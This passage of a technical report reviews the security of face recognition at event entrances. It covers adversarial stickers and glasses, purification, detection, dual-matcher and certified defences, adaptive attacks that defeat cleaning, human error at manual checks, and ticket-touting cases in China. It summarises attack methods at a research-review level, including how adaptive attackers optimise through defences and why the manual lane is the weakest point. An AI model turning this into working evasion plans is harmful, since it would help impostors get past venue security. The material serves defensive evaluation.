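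In *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2024) choose the patterns separately for each picture. They tested the method with simulated stickers on the foreheads of 1,000 people, all trying to pass as the same target. The ArcFace matcher accepted 744 of them without the defense and 16 after the pictures were cleaned.

The table compares some of the defences in that study. It also gives the equal error rate on ordinary pictures, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal.

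| Defence | Stickered faces accepted as the target | Equal error rate on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 0.44% |
| Smoothing (total variation minimisation) | 14.0% | 2.95% |
| Replacing small pieces of the image (quilting) | 7.8% | 8.77% |
| MTER, a network with adversarial training | 6.6% | 2.62% |
| MagNet, which reconstructs the image | 4.1% | 1.51% |
| PIN, an earlier method using face patterns | 2.4% | 1.95% |
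| Ren and colleagues' method | 1.6% | 1.01% |

At a match with the average Brazilian attendance, an FNMR of 0.44% means about 113 wrong refusals, 1.01% means about 260 and 8.77% means about 2,260. A real gate would refuse more people because it would need a stricter threshold than the equal-error one, which would let in far too many strangers.

The sticker result is encouraging because the attack was targeted and the test used many faces. But the stickers existed only in image files, and the similarity threshold was 0.2, lower than the 0.35 that *City Sentinel* uses. Ren and colleagues also class sticker attacks as black-box attacks, and their separate test with an attacker who knows the defence doesn't include stickers. Visible disguises computed on one network rarely work on another, so even an ordinary change of network might have defeated many of the stickers. This concern applies particularly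 to MTER, because it replaces the matcher.

Purification may also suit faint noise better than patches. *IAP* (2025), a paper on inconspicuous patches, notes that one family of cleaning methods was optimised for small changes across the whole image. Ren and colleagues tested their method on TALFW, a public set of faces altered with faint noise computed on other networks. It cut the equal error rate from 39.71% to 20.43%, while three defences that relied wholly or partly on adversarial training left the rate between 39% and 41%.

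Cleaning can also slow the gate. Ren and colleagues left quilting, smoothing and a third method out of one experiment because these methods needed too much computing. They don't report how long their own method takes per visitor, so an operator would have to measure whether it is fast enough for a walk-through lane.

### Attackers who know the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. If D is the cleaning step, the attacker stops maximising S(f(x + δ), b_t) and instead maximises

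S(f(D(x + δ)), b_t)

An attacker who knows that the defence cleans images before matching can include the cleaning step when searching for changes to an image, so the search tends to find changes that survive cleaning. Testing the defence only with attacks computed on the undefended matcher shows whether it stops attackers who don't know about it.

In *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the infrared laser team) tested two cleaning methods, PIN and DiffPure, in both ways. DiffPure adds random noise to a picture, then uses an image-generating network to remove the noise and, ideally, the attack.

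| Defence | Equal error rate on ordinary pictures | Success of an attack that ignores the defence | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 100% | Not applicable |
| PIN | 10.31% | 19.71% | 94.97% |
| DiffPure | 5.00% | 5.00% | 98.40% |

With DiffPure, the attack that ignored the defence succeeded 5% of the time. At the equal error rate, about 5% of undisguised strangers would also match a given person, so the attack gave no advantage. But when the attacker took DiffPure into account, the defence stopped almost no attacks. These attacks added faint noise to image files, and a worn disguise would probably succeed less often, but the drop in protection is too large to dismiss.

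False rejection rates were also high. At the average Brazilian attendance, PIN's 10.31% would mean about 2,660 wrong refusals, and DiffPure's 5% would mean about 1,290. PIN's equal error rate was only 1.95% in Ren and colleagues' test, so its false rejection rate evidently depends on the matcher and the photographs.

Ren and colleagues ran their own adaptive test, in which the attacker computed noise that would survive reconstruction from the 1,500 strongest face patterns. These include every pattern the defence can choose. The strongest attack raised the equal error rate from 14.19% to 38.68%. The defence still gave some protection, since the undefended matcher's rate was 99.71% under an ordinary attack. However, the attack used one fixed set of patterns, while the full defence chooses a new set for every picture. An attacker who modelled those choices might do better.

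Other defences have failed in the same way. Wu and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Tong and colleagues write that adaptive attacks have broken many defences against digital attacks on face recognition. Random cleaning doesn't necessarily help, because an attacker can optimise the average result over many random versions, just as designers of worn patches average over different angles and lighting.

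An attacker at a stadium may not know which defence the supplier uses. Wang and colleagues rank what an attacker might want from hardest to easiest to get, starting with the enrolled pictures, followed by the defence, the network and a photograph of the target. Developers, including outsourced ones, and the provider of a commercial matching service may know the network and the defence. Keeping a defence secret is a useful extra precaution, but an operator should assume it may get out.

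The benefit of occlusion training against glasses frames is one of the better-supported results, because Wu and colleagues computed the frames against the retrained network. The result for purification against stickers is less well supported because nobody has reported an adaptive sticker attack on it. The survey by Kilany and Mahfouz, which first appeared in August 2025, does little to settle the matter because it reports few adaptive tests. It describes newer training methods that lose less accuracy on ordinary pictures, but warns that defences can be fitted too closely to particular attacks.

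### Detecting altered pictures

A detector is meant to recognise an attack without repairing the image. Some detectors are classifiers trained on ordinary and altered images. Others look for unusual activity inside the matcher, or for a small region that affects the result far more than the rest of the face. *IAP* describes two patch detectors, SAC and PatchZero, that mark suspicious pixels so the system can neutralise them.

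Wu and colleagues consider detection weaker than a robust network, because knowing that a picture has been altered doesn't reveal its correct label. This matters less at a gate, which can stay closed and direct the visitor to an attendant. Detection is therefore more useful for event entry than for a driverless car, which has to interpret a road sign immediately.

In their survey, Kilany and Mahfouz describe FaceGuard, which leaves the matcher unchanged and cleans only the pictures it flags as attacks, so most genuine visitors avoid the loss of accuracy that cleaning causes. They report high detection accuracy but say that the method depends on modelling a wide range of attacks. They also say that common detectors have worked for faces only in very restricted settings, with few people and the same ones in training and testing, whereas an event's list is much longer and keeps changing.

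False alarms could be a particular problem at football matches, because face paint, scarves and hats resemble the large, colourful changes that a patch detector is designed to find. The experiments described here did not include painted supporters, so they don't show how often a detector would flag them.

An attacker who knows about the detector has to evade it as well as fool the matcher. This restricts the choice of disguise, which helps even if the detector is imperfect. *IAP* reports that most inconspicuous patch attacks are untargeted, because it is difficult to both hide a patch and steer the result to a chosen target.

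### Asking two matchers to agree

A gate can run two different networks and open only if both match the visitor to the same listed person. The benefit depends on how often the same disguise fools both. If each network accepts a share p of disguises and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that passes both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation between the errors (ρ) | Disguises that fool both networks |
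|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |

Adding a second network cuts the attacker's success tenfold if the two networks' errors are independent, but by less than half if their correlation is 0.5. Some correlation is likely, because a disguise that really resembles the target should fool any good matcher. Different networks can also share weaknesses, as the patch in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* showed.

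Correlation matters even more for undisguised strangers. Two independent networks, each with an FMR of one in a million, would both accept a stranger once in a trillion comparisons. With a correlation of only 0.1, they would do so about once in ten million, so adding the second network would make the gate ten times safer rather than a million times.

Using two networks takes roughly twice the computing and wrongly refuses more visitors. If each network refuses 1% of genuine visitors, the pair refuses 2.0% when their errors are independent and 1.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Similar networks therefore refuse fewer genuine visitors, but they also offer less protection.

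FACESEC suggests that a second network helps while the attacker doesn't know its design. In the closed-set test, visible disguises computed on other networks passed as the target at most 2% of the time. The benefit may largely disappear if the attacker knows both networks. Wang and colleagues computed pictures that were each meant to match one target on two networks at once, using a different photograph of the target from the enrolled one. Of these pictures, 92.26% passed FaceNet and 91.70% passed InsightFace, an implementation of ArcFace, so at least about 84% passed both.

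Those pictures contained faint noise and went straight to the software. Glasses or a sticker would leave an attacker less room to fool two networks at once, so a second matcher might give better protection at a gate. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2017 study titled "Ensembles of weak defenses are not strong". An operator should therefore choose a second matcher that is good on its own and comes from a supplier with different training data and a different design.

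### What a mathematical guarantee covers

A certified defence proves that no change below a stated size can alter the decision. The proof applies to every possible attack of that size, so a cleverer attacker can't overturn it. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derives a guarantee for systems that compare a template with stored examples:

r = γ / L

Here γ is the shortest distance from the template to a point where the decision changes. L limits how much the network can magnify a change, so a change of length d in the picture moves the template by at most L × d. The decision can't change unless the picture changes by at least r.

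Adding people to the list can weaken the guarantee. The stranger with the template (1, 0, 0) is 48 degrees from Ana's template and 71 from Ben's, and the gate opens within 44 degrees. If L is 1, the geometric guarantee for a gate that compares him only with Ben is sin(71° − 44°), or about 0.45. If Ana is also on the list, it falls to sin(48° − 44°), or about 0.07, because he needs to match only the nearer of the two.

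Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* that a Lipschitz constant (L) of 1 is enough to guarantee that open-set face matching withstands image changes up to a certain size. They describe this as the first such result for this setting, since earlier methods relied on a classifier's fixed outputs. The size of change covered grows with the length of the template before scaling. It was very small with ordinary training, so they developed a training method that allows larger guarantees. They call their implementation a proof of concept.

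Glasses frames produce a large change by this measure. If colour values run from 0 to 1, and frames cover 6.5% of a 112 by 112 colour picture and change each value there by 0.5, the total change has a length of about 25. A guarantee for changes of length up to 1 would not apply to such frames.

Randomised smoothing provides robustness guarantees by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking the most common answer. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied it to realistic changes that preserve a person's identity. The networks had resisted the attacks the researchers tried, but only a very small share of faces had a guarantee. The paper concludes that stronger attacks can fool the networks, though a missing guarantee only leaves that possibility open.

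Smoothing is also slow and gives little protection against visible patches. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each picture, so a visitor would wait five seconds if the network needed five milliseconds per copy. Accuracy was below 20% even against relatively weak attacks using glasses frames.

Guarantees against patches assume a limit on the patch's area instead of its strength. PatchCleanser, a method for image classifiers, covers different parts of the picture in turn. A whitelist gate could use a simpler rule and open only if every covered picture matches the same listed person. For a 112 by 112 pixel picture, 36 overlapping squares of 43 by 43 are enough for at least one to completely hide any patch of up to 30 by 30. With that square covered, the picture is the same as it would be without the patch, so the patch can't create a match that the rest of the attacker's face wouldn't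 produce.

This guarantee follows from the rule and holds for any name on the list, whatever pattern the patch contains. It applies only after the software has aligned the face, so it doesn't cover a patch that disrupts alignment. Glasses frames span the face, and a square large enough to hide them would also hide both eyes. Genuine visitors would have to match 36 times with part of their face hidden, which would increase wrong refusals, though only a test could establish by how much. At five milliseconds per picture, the check would take about 0.2 seconds.

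### Protecting one name or the whole list

Most of the targeted tests measured how well a defense kept an attacker from being matched to one chosen person. This suits a gate with ticket binding but not one that searches the whole list.

In Ren and colleagues' sticker test, 1.6% of faces still passed as the target after cleaning. If an attacker had the same chance against any listed person and designed a separate sticker for each of 50 people, there would be a 55% chance that at least one sticker would work, assuming independent results. A defence that stops 98.4% of attempts against one person may therefore offer limited protection to even a short list, provided that the attacker has photographs of the people on it and can rehearse on the same system.

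Wang and colleagues tested an attack that needs no photographs of the people on the list. They computed one picture from the faces of 50 people and compared it with 108 others. It matched 0% to 7.31% of the 108 on FaceNet and 15.83% to 39.44% on InsightFace, depending on the photographs used. The InsightFace threshold was very loose, with an equal error rate of 6.23%, so the best result was about six times the rate at which an ordinary stranger would match. They did not test this attack against PIN or DiffPure, so its success against a defended list is unknown.

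Of the defences described here, only the guarantees extend to a whole list without a new experiment, because the calculation can use the nearest listed person. An operator using any other method would need to count every false match in its tests, including matches to people the attacker wasn't trying to impersonate.

### No test at the scale of an event

No published study appears to have tested these defences at a working event gate or with a list of tens of thousands of people. Wu and colleagues tested with ten people, Tong and colleagues with 100, and Ren and colleagues with 1,000 faces and one target. All three altered image files, and none measured how many visitors per minute a defended gate could admit.

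Physical tests are also hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises researchers for testing patches digitally or without a systematic method, and says that success rates counted over video frames don't allow a fair comparison. It addresses this by displaying each patch on a screen at the same position, size and angle. Event operators could similarly record volunteers with and without disguises at a real gate, then run every candidate defence on the same recordings.

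The recordings should include thousands of ordinary visitors, so that the operator can count wrong refusals at the threshold it intends to use. The operator could also use them to measure how much each defence slows the system. To test adaptive attacks, someone who knows the chosen defence would have to design new disguises and try them at the gate, because disguises recorded before the operator chose the defence could make it look safer than it is.

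## Studies of human checking at the gate

An attendant can overrule the software, whether it accepted or refused a visitor, and may have to compare the visitor's face with a photograph to decide. People do this easily with friends, even when the picture is poor, but they often make mistakes with strangers, and most visitors to an event are strangers to the staff.

### How often people accept the wrong face

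In a study published in 1997, the psychologist Richard Kemp and colleagues tested photo credit cards in a London supermarket. The Independent's *Photo-cards lose credit* (1995) had already reported the results. Six regular cashiers, who knew that some cards would be false, served 44 students posing as shoppers. The cashiers accepted 64% of the cards that showed someone similar to the shopper and 35% of those that showed someone who looked different. They also rejected 14% of the valid cards.

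Passport officers did better in a similar test but still made many mistakes. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 30 Australian officers compared live students with photographs on a laptop, with up to ten seconds for each. They accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each false one from a small, varied group of students. An impostor who could pick a lookalike from a larger group would probably succeed more often. Someone with a tout's ticket might succeed less often, because the named holder could be of a different age or sex.

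Having to check something else as well can make people less careful about the face. In *Checking ID-cards for the sale of restricted goods*, Robertson and Burton (2021) showed people pictures of customers with driving licences and asked whether they would sell them alcohol. When the licence gave an adult age but belonged to somebody else, working cashiers accepted it 34% of the time, and people without cashier experience accepted it 55% of the time. People usually get the same face pairs wrong 10% to 18% of the time when they see them without a card. Robertson and Burton suggest that people who see a valid date of birth expect the rest of the card to be valid too. A valid ticket might have the same effect at a gate, though they didn't test tickets.

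| Who checked | Whose photograph the impostor presented | Impostors accepted | Genuine people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six supermarket cashiers | Someone similar | 64% | 14% |
| The same cashiers | Someone who looked different | 35% | 14% |
| 30 passport officers | The most similar student available | 14% | 6% |
| 18 cashiers, judging pictures | Someone similar, of adult age | 34% | About 4% |
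| 18 people without experience, judging pictures | Someone similar, of adult age | 55% | About 4% |

It is unclear how much experience helps. White and colleagues found no link between an officer's accuracy and length of service, and on a standard test the officers scored 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general public. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites a later study in which German passport officers outperformed novices, although those with longer service did worse. Another found a modest advantage for passport staff. Differences between individuals are much larger. Some of White and colleagues' officers made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%.

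### When almost everyone is genuine

In many experiments, half the pairs of faces show two different people, whereas an attendant might check hundreds of genuine visitors before meeting an impostor. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatches when these made up half the pairs, but nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. The usual explanation is that people who rarely see an impostor demand stronger evidence before they call a pair a mismatch, and attribute differences in the nose or jaw to age, weight or the camera.

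In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) found the same pattern in people who had checked identity cards professionally for at least a year. Their first experiment included only 24 such people, but they also found no benefit from professional experience in two further experiments.

The size of the effect is disputed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared mismatch rates of 50%, 10% and 5% and found no significant difference in accuracy. However, each participant saw only four mismatches at 10% and two at 5%, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. Kokje and colleagues also note that Papesh and Goldinger told participants about their mistakes, while the studies that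 found no effect did not.

Long shifts and queues make human checkers less accurate. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people missed more mismatches as a session went on, and others in which time pressure reduced accuracy. *Face matching in a long task* found that neither enforced rest nor moving between desks maintained accuracy.

### The influence of the software's answer

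At a gate with face recognition, the attendant usually knows the software's decision before looking closely at the visitor. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. A label giving an earlier decision shifted the ratings towards that decision, whether the researchers attributed it to a computer or to a person. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the software's decisions had more influence when masks covered part of the face. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely on the software more when they are hurried.

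Advice from facial recognition software raises or lowers people's accuracy at matching faces, depending on whether the advice is right. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 94 people judged face pairs with advice from FaceNet, which was right about 93% of the time. Their accuracy was about 19 percentage points higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong. With wrong advice, they did worse than people normally did without any. Part of that drop may be because the pairs FaceNet got wrong were also harder for people.

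However, people sometimes overrule the software when it is right. Mueller and colleagues used software that made no errors on their 160 pairs and told participants that its accuracy on similar tests was over 99.9%. Every participant still overruled it at least once, so none matched its score. An attendant can therefore let in an impostor whom the software has correctly refused.

In a targeted attack, the attendant has to catch the software's false matches. With 50,000 people enrolled and a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, software that searches the whole list accepts 4.9% of undisguised strangers. If attendants stopped 86% of these, as the passport officers did with false photographs, 0.7% of strangers would get in. But the search picks the most similar face on the list, so the attendant tends to have a harder comparison than the officers did. If attendants accepted 64% of them,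 as the cashiers did with lookalikes, 3.1% of strangers would get in.

The higher figure may be closer to the truth. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that untrained people made errors on more than half the candidate lists that a commercial product returned from passport photographs. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better. However, Mueller and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between human and software judgments of similarity, so some faces that fool the software will look obviously different to an attendant.

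### Fooling a machine and a guard together

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that an attacker at a whitelist checkpoint with human guards would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise that fooled both the guard and the software to glasses that fooled only the software. Because recognition software makes mistakes, the operator might also tell the guard to compare each visitor with the matched photograph. Printed eyeglass frames would then be a poor choice, since the wearer would still not look like the target.

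The chance of entry is the chance that the disguise fools the software multiplied by the chance that the attendant then lets the person through. As an invented example, suppose that computed glasses fool the software 90% of the time and the attendant 10% of the time, while a prosthetic disguise fools the software 40% of the time and the attendant 60%. The glasses then succeed in 9% of attempts and the prosthetic in 24%. The glasses would become the better choice if they fooled the attendant more than about 27% of the time.

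At an unattended lane, the glasses succeed 90% of the time and the prosthetic 40%, so the argument no longer applies. But Gilmer and colleagues also argue more broadly that attackers generally choose the easiest method that works. At a lane without staff or effective presentation attack detection (PAD), an attacker could hold up a photograph of the target instead.

Hurried staff are an intermediate case. Gilmer and colleagues note that if the guard doesn't compare faces, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious. Brightly patterned glasses would stand out at an office door but perhaps not among football supporters in face paint and novelty hats. A plainer disguise, such as a false moustache, would attract even less attention.

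People can also sometimes spot a prosthetic disguise. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (2020) tested whether 54 visitors to the London Science Museum would notice a realistic silicone mask. The visitors played passport officers and sat two metres from a man wearing the mask. Only 13% mentioned a mask when asked whether there was any other reason to refuse him entry. Even after the researchers explained mask fraud and asked directly whether he was wearing a mask, 10% thought he wasn't.

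The mask easily passed for a real face, but it rarely worked for impersonating a particular person. About half the visitors saw a passport showing a real person who resembled the mask, and only 8% of them, roughly two people, accepted the wearer as that person. The mask was a stock model, and one made from the target's face would presumably do better but cost more.

Masks are harder to notice from a distance. *Hyper-realistic face masks* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier experiment in which 6% of passers-by noticed the mask without being asked directly at five metres, and nobody did at ten. Attendants who watch several lanes from a distance are therefore unlikely to spot a good mask. Software may be more useful, since the best algorithm in NIST's PAD test missed no silicone masks.

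Gilmer and colleagues' conclusion is convincing for a gate where staff actually compare faces, but it rests on reasoning, and nobody appears to have tested computed glasses and a prosthetic disguise against the same software and guards. Their comparison also leaves out attacks that need no disguise. If an impostor has enrolled their own face under Ana's name, even a careful attendant will see a match.

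Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attack in which the attacker turns up without preparation and hopes for an error. Defences that increase ordinary errors make this attack more likely to work. At a whitelist gate, false matches help the attacker directly, and false rejections help indirectly by filling the lane where staff check people by hand.

### The manual lane

If the gates wrongly refuse 1% of 60,000 visitors, staff have 600 people to check, which takes ten staff-hours at one minute each. Cutting each check to 20 seconds would save two thirds of that time but would leave less time to look at each face.

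An impostor whom the gate refuses joins the same queue. If *g* is the chance of passing the gate and *q* the chance of passing the manual check, the chance of getting in is

P = g + (1 − g)q

At a gate that compares each visitor with one ticket holder, the chance *g* of accepting an undisguised stranger might be one in a million. If attendants accept 14% of impostors, the overall chance P that a stranger gets in is about 14%, or 140,000 times the chance at the gate alone. A stricter threshold that cut *g* by a factor of 100 would leave P at about 14% and send more genuine visitors to the manual lane. About seven of 50 people with touts' tickets would get in. If attendants accepted 35%, as the supermarket cashiers did when the photograph looked different, 17 or 18 would get in.

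An impostor may therefore prefer this lane to any technical attack, because it requires no knowledge of the network and may have no PAD. If 50 impostors joined the 600 genuine visitors, 92% of the people in the lane would still be genuine, so attendants would learn to blame the camera. A warning that is usually wrong probably has less effect on them, although the software's refusal ought to make them more suspicious, given how labels influence people. Robertson and Burton add that most cashiers feel under pressure and are uncomfortable asking customers for identification, and an attendant facing an angry queue may feel the same.

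If attendants refused everyone who looked doubtful and made the same errors as the passport officers, they would turn away 6% of the 600 genuine visitors, or 36 people whom the gate had already wrongly rejected. The lane therefore needs a further step for doubtful cases, such as referral to a supervisor with access to the account.

### Better photographs and better checkers

Showing staff the enrolled photograph is the obvious improvement, since otherwise they can check only the ticket and any documents. The picture should be recent. In a second test by White and colleagues, people compared new photographs with ones taken two years earlier or with official identity photographs, and recognised only 70.9% of the true pairs. *Unfamiliar face matching, within-person variability, and multiple-image arrays* (2021) mentions research suggesting that several pictures may work better than one. A club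 could add staff-verified pictures from a season-ticket holder's earlier visits.

A photograph does not help staff check someone's identity if the photograph itself is fake. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, individual participants spotted between 14% and 100% of pictures that blended two faces equally. Participants who were good at comparing ordinary faces were not reliably better at spotting these blends.

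The order of the checks may matter too. Across Robertson and Burton's three experiments, people who said they had looked at the face before the date of birth accepted 26% of the false adult licences, compared with 52% for those who said they had looked at the date first. The participants chose their own order, so the more careful ones may have preferred to start with the face. Still, venues could ask attendants to check the face before the ticket at no extra expense.

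An operator could also replace the software's "match" or "no match" with a similarity score. Mueller and colleagues found that people shown a score were less biased towards "match" and trusted the software less when the score was close to the threshold. Kokje and colleagues found that adding a score to the decision raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points and didn't help when the software was wrong. A score is therefore unlikely to help an attendant catch a false match that the software has scored highly.

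Choosing staff who are good at matching faces looks more promising. Officers who did well on a standard test of 40 face pairs also caught more impostors in White and colleagues' live test, although the correlation was moderate and involved only 28 people. An event organiser could give this test to temporary staff and put the best scorers in the manual lane. The test would not identify people who are good at noticing masks, because Robertson and colleagues found no link between that ability and face matching.

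Training has helped less. Almost all the Australian officers had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature, yet they did no better than the public. White and colleagues report modest gains from telling trainees after each decision whether they were right. Teaching people to use informative features that novices undervalue can also help, mainly when those features are clearly visible, so a scarf or poor lighting at the entrance would reduce the benefit.

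### A second factor and a duplicate-entry alarm

A second factor is something a visitor must have or know in addition to having the right face. In the manual lane, it could be an identity document or a code sent to the ticket holder's phone. If attendants accept 14% of impostors and only one impostor in ten can supply the second factor, the success rate falls to 1.4%, provided the two are independent. They often won't be, because a brother who lends a ticket may look similar and also lend his phone. A cooperative seller can also pass on a code. A document is harder to borrow for an evening, but checking 600 of them at 30 seconds each would add five staff-hours.

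An alarm that sounds when one identity enters twice can catch an impostor who has fooled both the software and the attendant, but only if the real person also comes. Suppose ten strangers pass as ten listed people who know nothing about it, and nine of those people attend. The alarm sounds nine times. If either person is equally likely to arrive first, staff can stop the stranger at the gate in four or five cases. In the others, the stranger is already inside and the alarm sounds when the listed person arrives.

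Staff therefore cannot assume that the second arrival is the impostor. They need both the picture from the first entry and the enrolled photograph, and they have to make two of the comparisons that people find difficult. The ticket shows which seat the first visitor should be in, but an intruder may sit elsewhere. The alarm does not catch anyone who bought a ticket from its named holder, because the seller stays at home. It may also sound for people who leave and return, unless the gates record exits.

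No published trials seem to have tested either measure at event gates. Both are cheap compared with a second matcher, and their effectiveness does not depend on how good the disguise is.

### Planned test impostors

A venue can test its own staff by sending people to the gate with other people's tickets. If attendants caught all 30 impostors in a test, the venue could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 10% of similar ones. Some testers should resemble the ticket holders, and the test should cover the manual lane as well as the automatic gates.

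Regular tests probably won't keep staff alert as well. Adding 60 test impostors to 600 genuine visitors would make impostors about 9% of the queue, close to the 10% at which Papesh and Goldinger's participants missed nearly half of them. An even split between impostors and genuine visitors would take 600 testers. Weatherford and colleagues (2021) also report that short periods of frequent mismatches did not remove the bias in earlier experiments.

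Telling attendants whether their decisions were correct may make them worse at detecting impostors. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues gave feedback to some participants but not others in *You shall not pass* (2020). In one experiment, which used photographs taken at least six months apart, making false cards rare reduced detection only among participants who received feedback. One explanation is that people learn from feedback how rare impostors are. The experiment had only about nine students in each combination of conditions, so this is weak evidence against feedback at a real gate.

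White and colleagues found modest gains from feedback, which suggests a compromise. Organisers could give feedback in training, with equal numbers of matching and mismatching faces, and use test impostors during events mainly to measure the miss rate. Attendants would still need to hear about serious failures, preferably after their shift, so that the news couldn't affect how they judged the next person in the queue.

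## Field reports of people evading identity checks

Recent reports from China and Brazil describe people trying to get past identity checks with resold tickets, bought guest-list places, a false job or someone else's identity. Only one of these methods relied on fooling a face matcher, and it was used on online accounts, not at events. The table ranks the cases by source quality, best first.

| Case | Source | What failed |
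|---|---|---|
| Resold tickets at a Shanghai comedy show, September 2026 | Police statement | Nothing, for the people refused entry |
| Touts using buyers' accounts in Shanghai, July 2026 | Police statement, republished by a games website | The ticket platform's limits on automated buying |
| Places for sale on the list for a Nanjing concert, October 2026 | Two news organisations' enquiries among touts | The list, if the offers were genuine |
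| Fan posing as a security guard in Shanghai, August 2026 | Broadcaster's short post | Nothing, because the attempt failed at the ticket check |
| Lookalike fraud in Brazil, 2026 | Company that sells fraud prevention | The matcher, during sign-up for accounts |
| Altered records on door terminals, undated | Security company's general warning | The device, though the warning describes no actual incident |

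### China's real-name concerts

In April 2023 China's culture ministry told organisers to put at least 70% of the approved number of places on public sale, according to Nanhai Today's *文化和旅游部:加强演出市场管理规范演出市场秩序* (2023). The singer Jay Chou's concerts in Tianjin that September did not require real-name registration. Touts bought stacks of tickets and asked as much as 100,000 yuan for one that had cost 2,000 yuan (about US$275).

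Shine's *Real-name registration upgraded to crack down on concert scalpers* describes the stricter rules that followed within days for performances with more than 5,000 spectators. Buyers must give their real name and identity card number, and can buy one ticket per number. At the entrance they scan their face and their card. They can return a ticket up to 48 hours before the concert, but they can't resell it.

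Organisers must now put at least 85% of tickets on public sale. They can hold back the other 15%, but must register the users' details for those tickets 24 hours before the start. Yang (2023), in *Tighter rules to prevent ticket scalping*, reports that the authorities will label organisers "untrustworthy entities" if they sell too few tickets publicly or help touts.

The gate probably compares the visitor's face with the picture from their identity card, which would make this a 1:1 check. If so, submitting a false selfie would not help, because the reference picture comes from the state. But the organiser still controls which identity numbers have a ticket.

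Some evidence suggests that the check works against ordinary resale. *Shanghai shows ticket scalping can be eradicated* (2023), a China Daily commentary, reports that touts began refunding tickets en masse on the first day of Chou's Shanghai concerts in October 2023, because the organisers required the buyer and the spectator to be the same person. The refunds suggest that touts did not expect their customers to get in. The commentary also reports that some other organisers promised strict matching and then quietly allowed "one transfer and one gift". That exception lets a tout buy a ticket and pass it on within the rules.

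On 11 September 2026, some of the audience for a comedy show at a Shanghai theatre could not get through real-name verification at the door. According to the police statement in 第一财经's *上海警方严查严处倒卖门票“黄牛”* (2026), three people had bought tickets online and resold 104 of them at a profit of more than 18,000 yuan, and another three had resold eight. The police also penalised a woman for posting that about 80% of the audience held touts' tickets and couldn't get in, a figure they called false. They gave no figure of their own, so the check's miss rate is unknown. The statement doesn't mention face recognition, and a mismatch between the ticket and the identity card may have been enough to stop these visitors.

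### Buying a place on the list

A ticket in the wrong name may fail at the door, so touts have a reason to sell places in the right name. China National Radio investigated this trade in October 2026, before a concert in Nanjing. In *网传明星演唱会门票被炒至25万元一张，“强实名制”后，天价黄牛票为何屡禁不止？*, 韩 and 夏 (2026) report that the venue holds about 20,000 people and that more than three million had marked the concert as one they wanted to see. An organiser that held back the full 15% would have about 3,000 places to allocate privately.

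Several touts offered the reporters an "entered ticket" (录入票). The buyer gives the tout identity card details, the tout passes them on, and somebody with access enters them in the organiser's unsold share. Three to seven days before the concert, an electronic ticket appears in the buyer's own account on the public ticketing platform. Touts wanted 11,500 to 32,000 yuan for an entered ticket with a face value of 1,960 yuan, about six to 16 times as much. That price covered entry but not a particular seat, which cost more, at about 50,000 yuan for a place in the first three rows.

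The head of a performance agency confirmed to the reporters that entered tickets come from the 15%, which normally includes places for sponsors, the media and local bodies. On the same day, *门票炒至25万元？* (苗, 2026) reported similar offers for the Nanjing concert, some at nearly 20 times face value. Customer service at the ticketing platform Damai replied that touts were behind the offers and that customers could report them.

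The buyer's face, identity card and ticket all match at the gate, so a stricter threshold, better presentation attack detection (PAD) or a more careful attendant would make no difference. The problem is in the list, where someone has given a paying customer a place meant for a guest.

The abuse is in selling the places, which the software can't detect. Unlike someone who breaks into a database, the person who enters the name may be authorised to use the system, and the organiser may allocate these places privately. 韩 and 夏 describe the result as a grey area that grew out of what the rules permit.

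The reporters did not follow a buyer through the gate, so their evidence shows that touts offered entry, but not that anyone got in. Some offers are certainly false. A rumoured price of 250,000 yuan for the front row caused public anger, but several touts told China National Radio that it was hype. 东方财富网's *人民日报评演唱会票被炒至25万* (2026) reports that the ticketing platform later said touts had advertised that price without having any ticket to sell. A fraudster with no access to the list could advertise entered tickets in the same way and keep the money.

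Still, two news organisations found the same product, touts described how it works in similar terms, and someone in the trade confirmed where the places come from, so at least some of these tickets are probably real. Even a small number would let in more people than chance errors by the matcher. If touts sold 1% of the 3,000 places, 30 people would get in. A ticket-bound gate with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million would have to check about 30 million strangers to admit as many by accident.

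### Shared accounts

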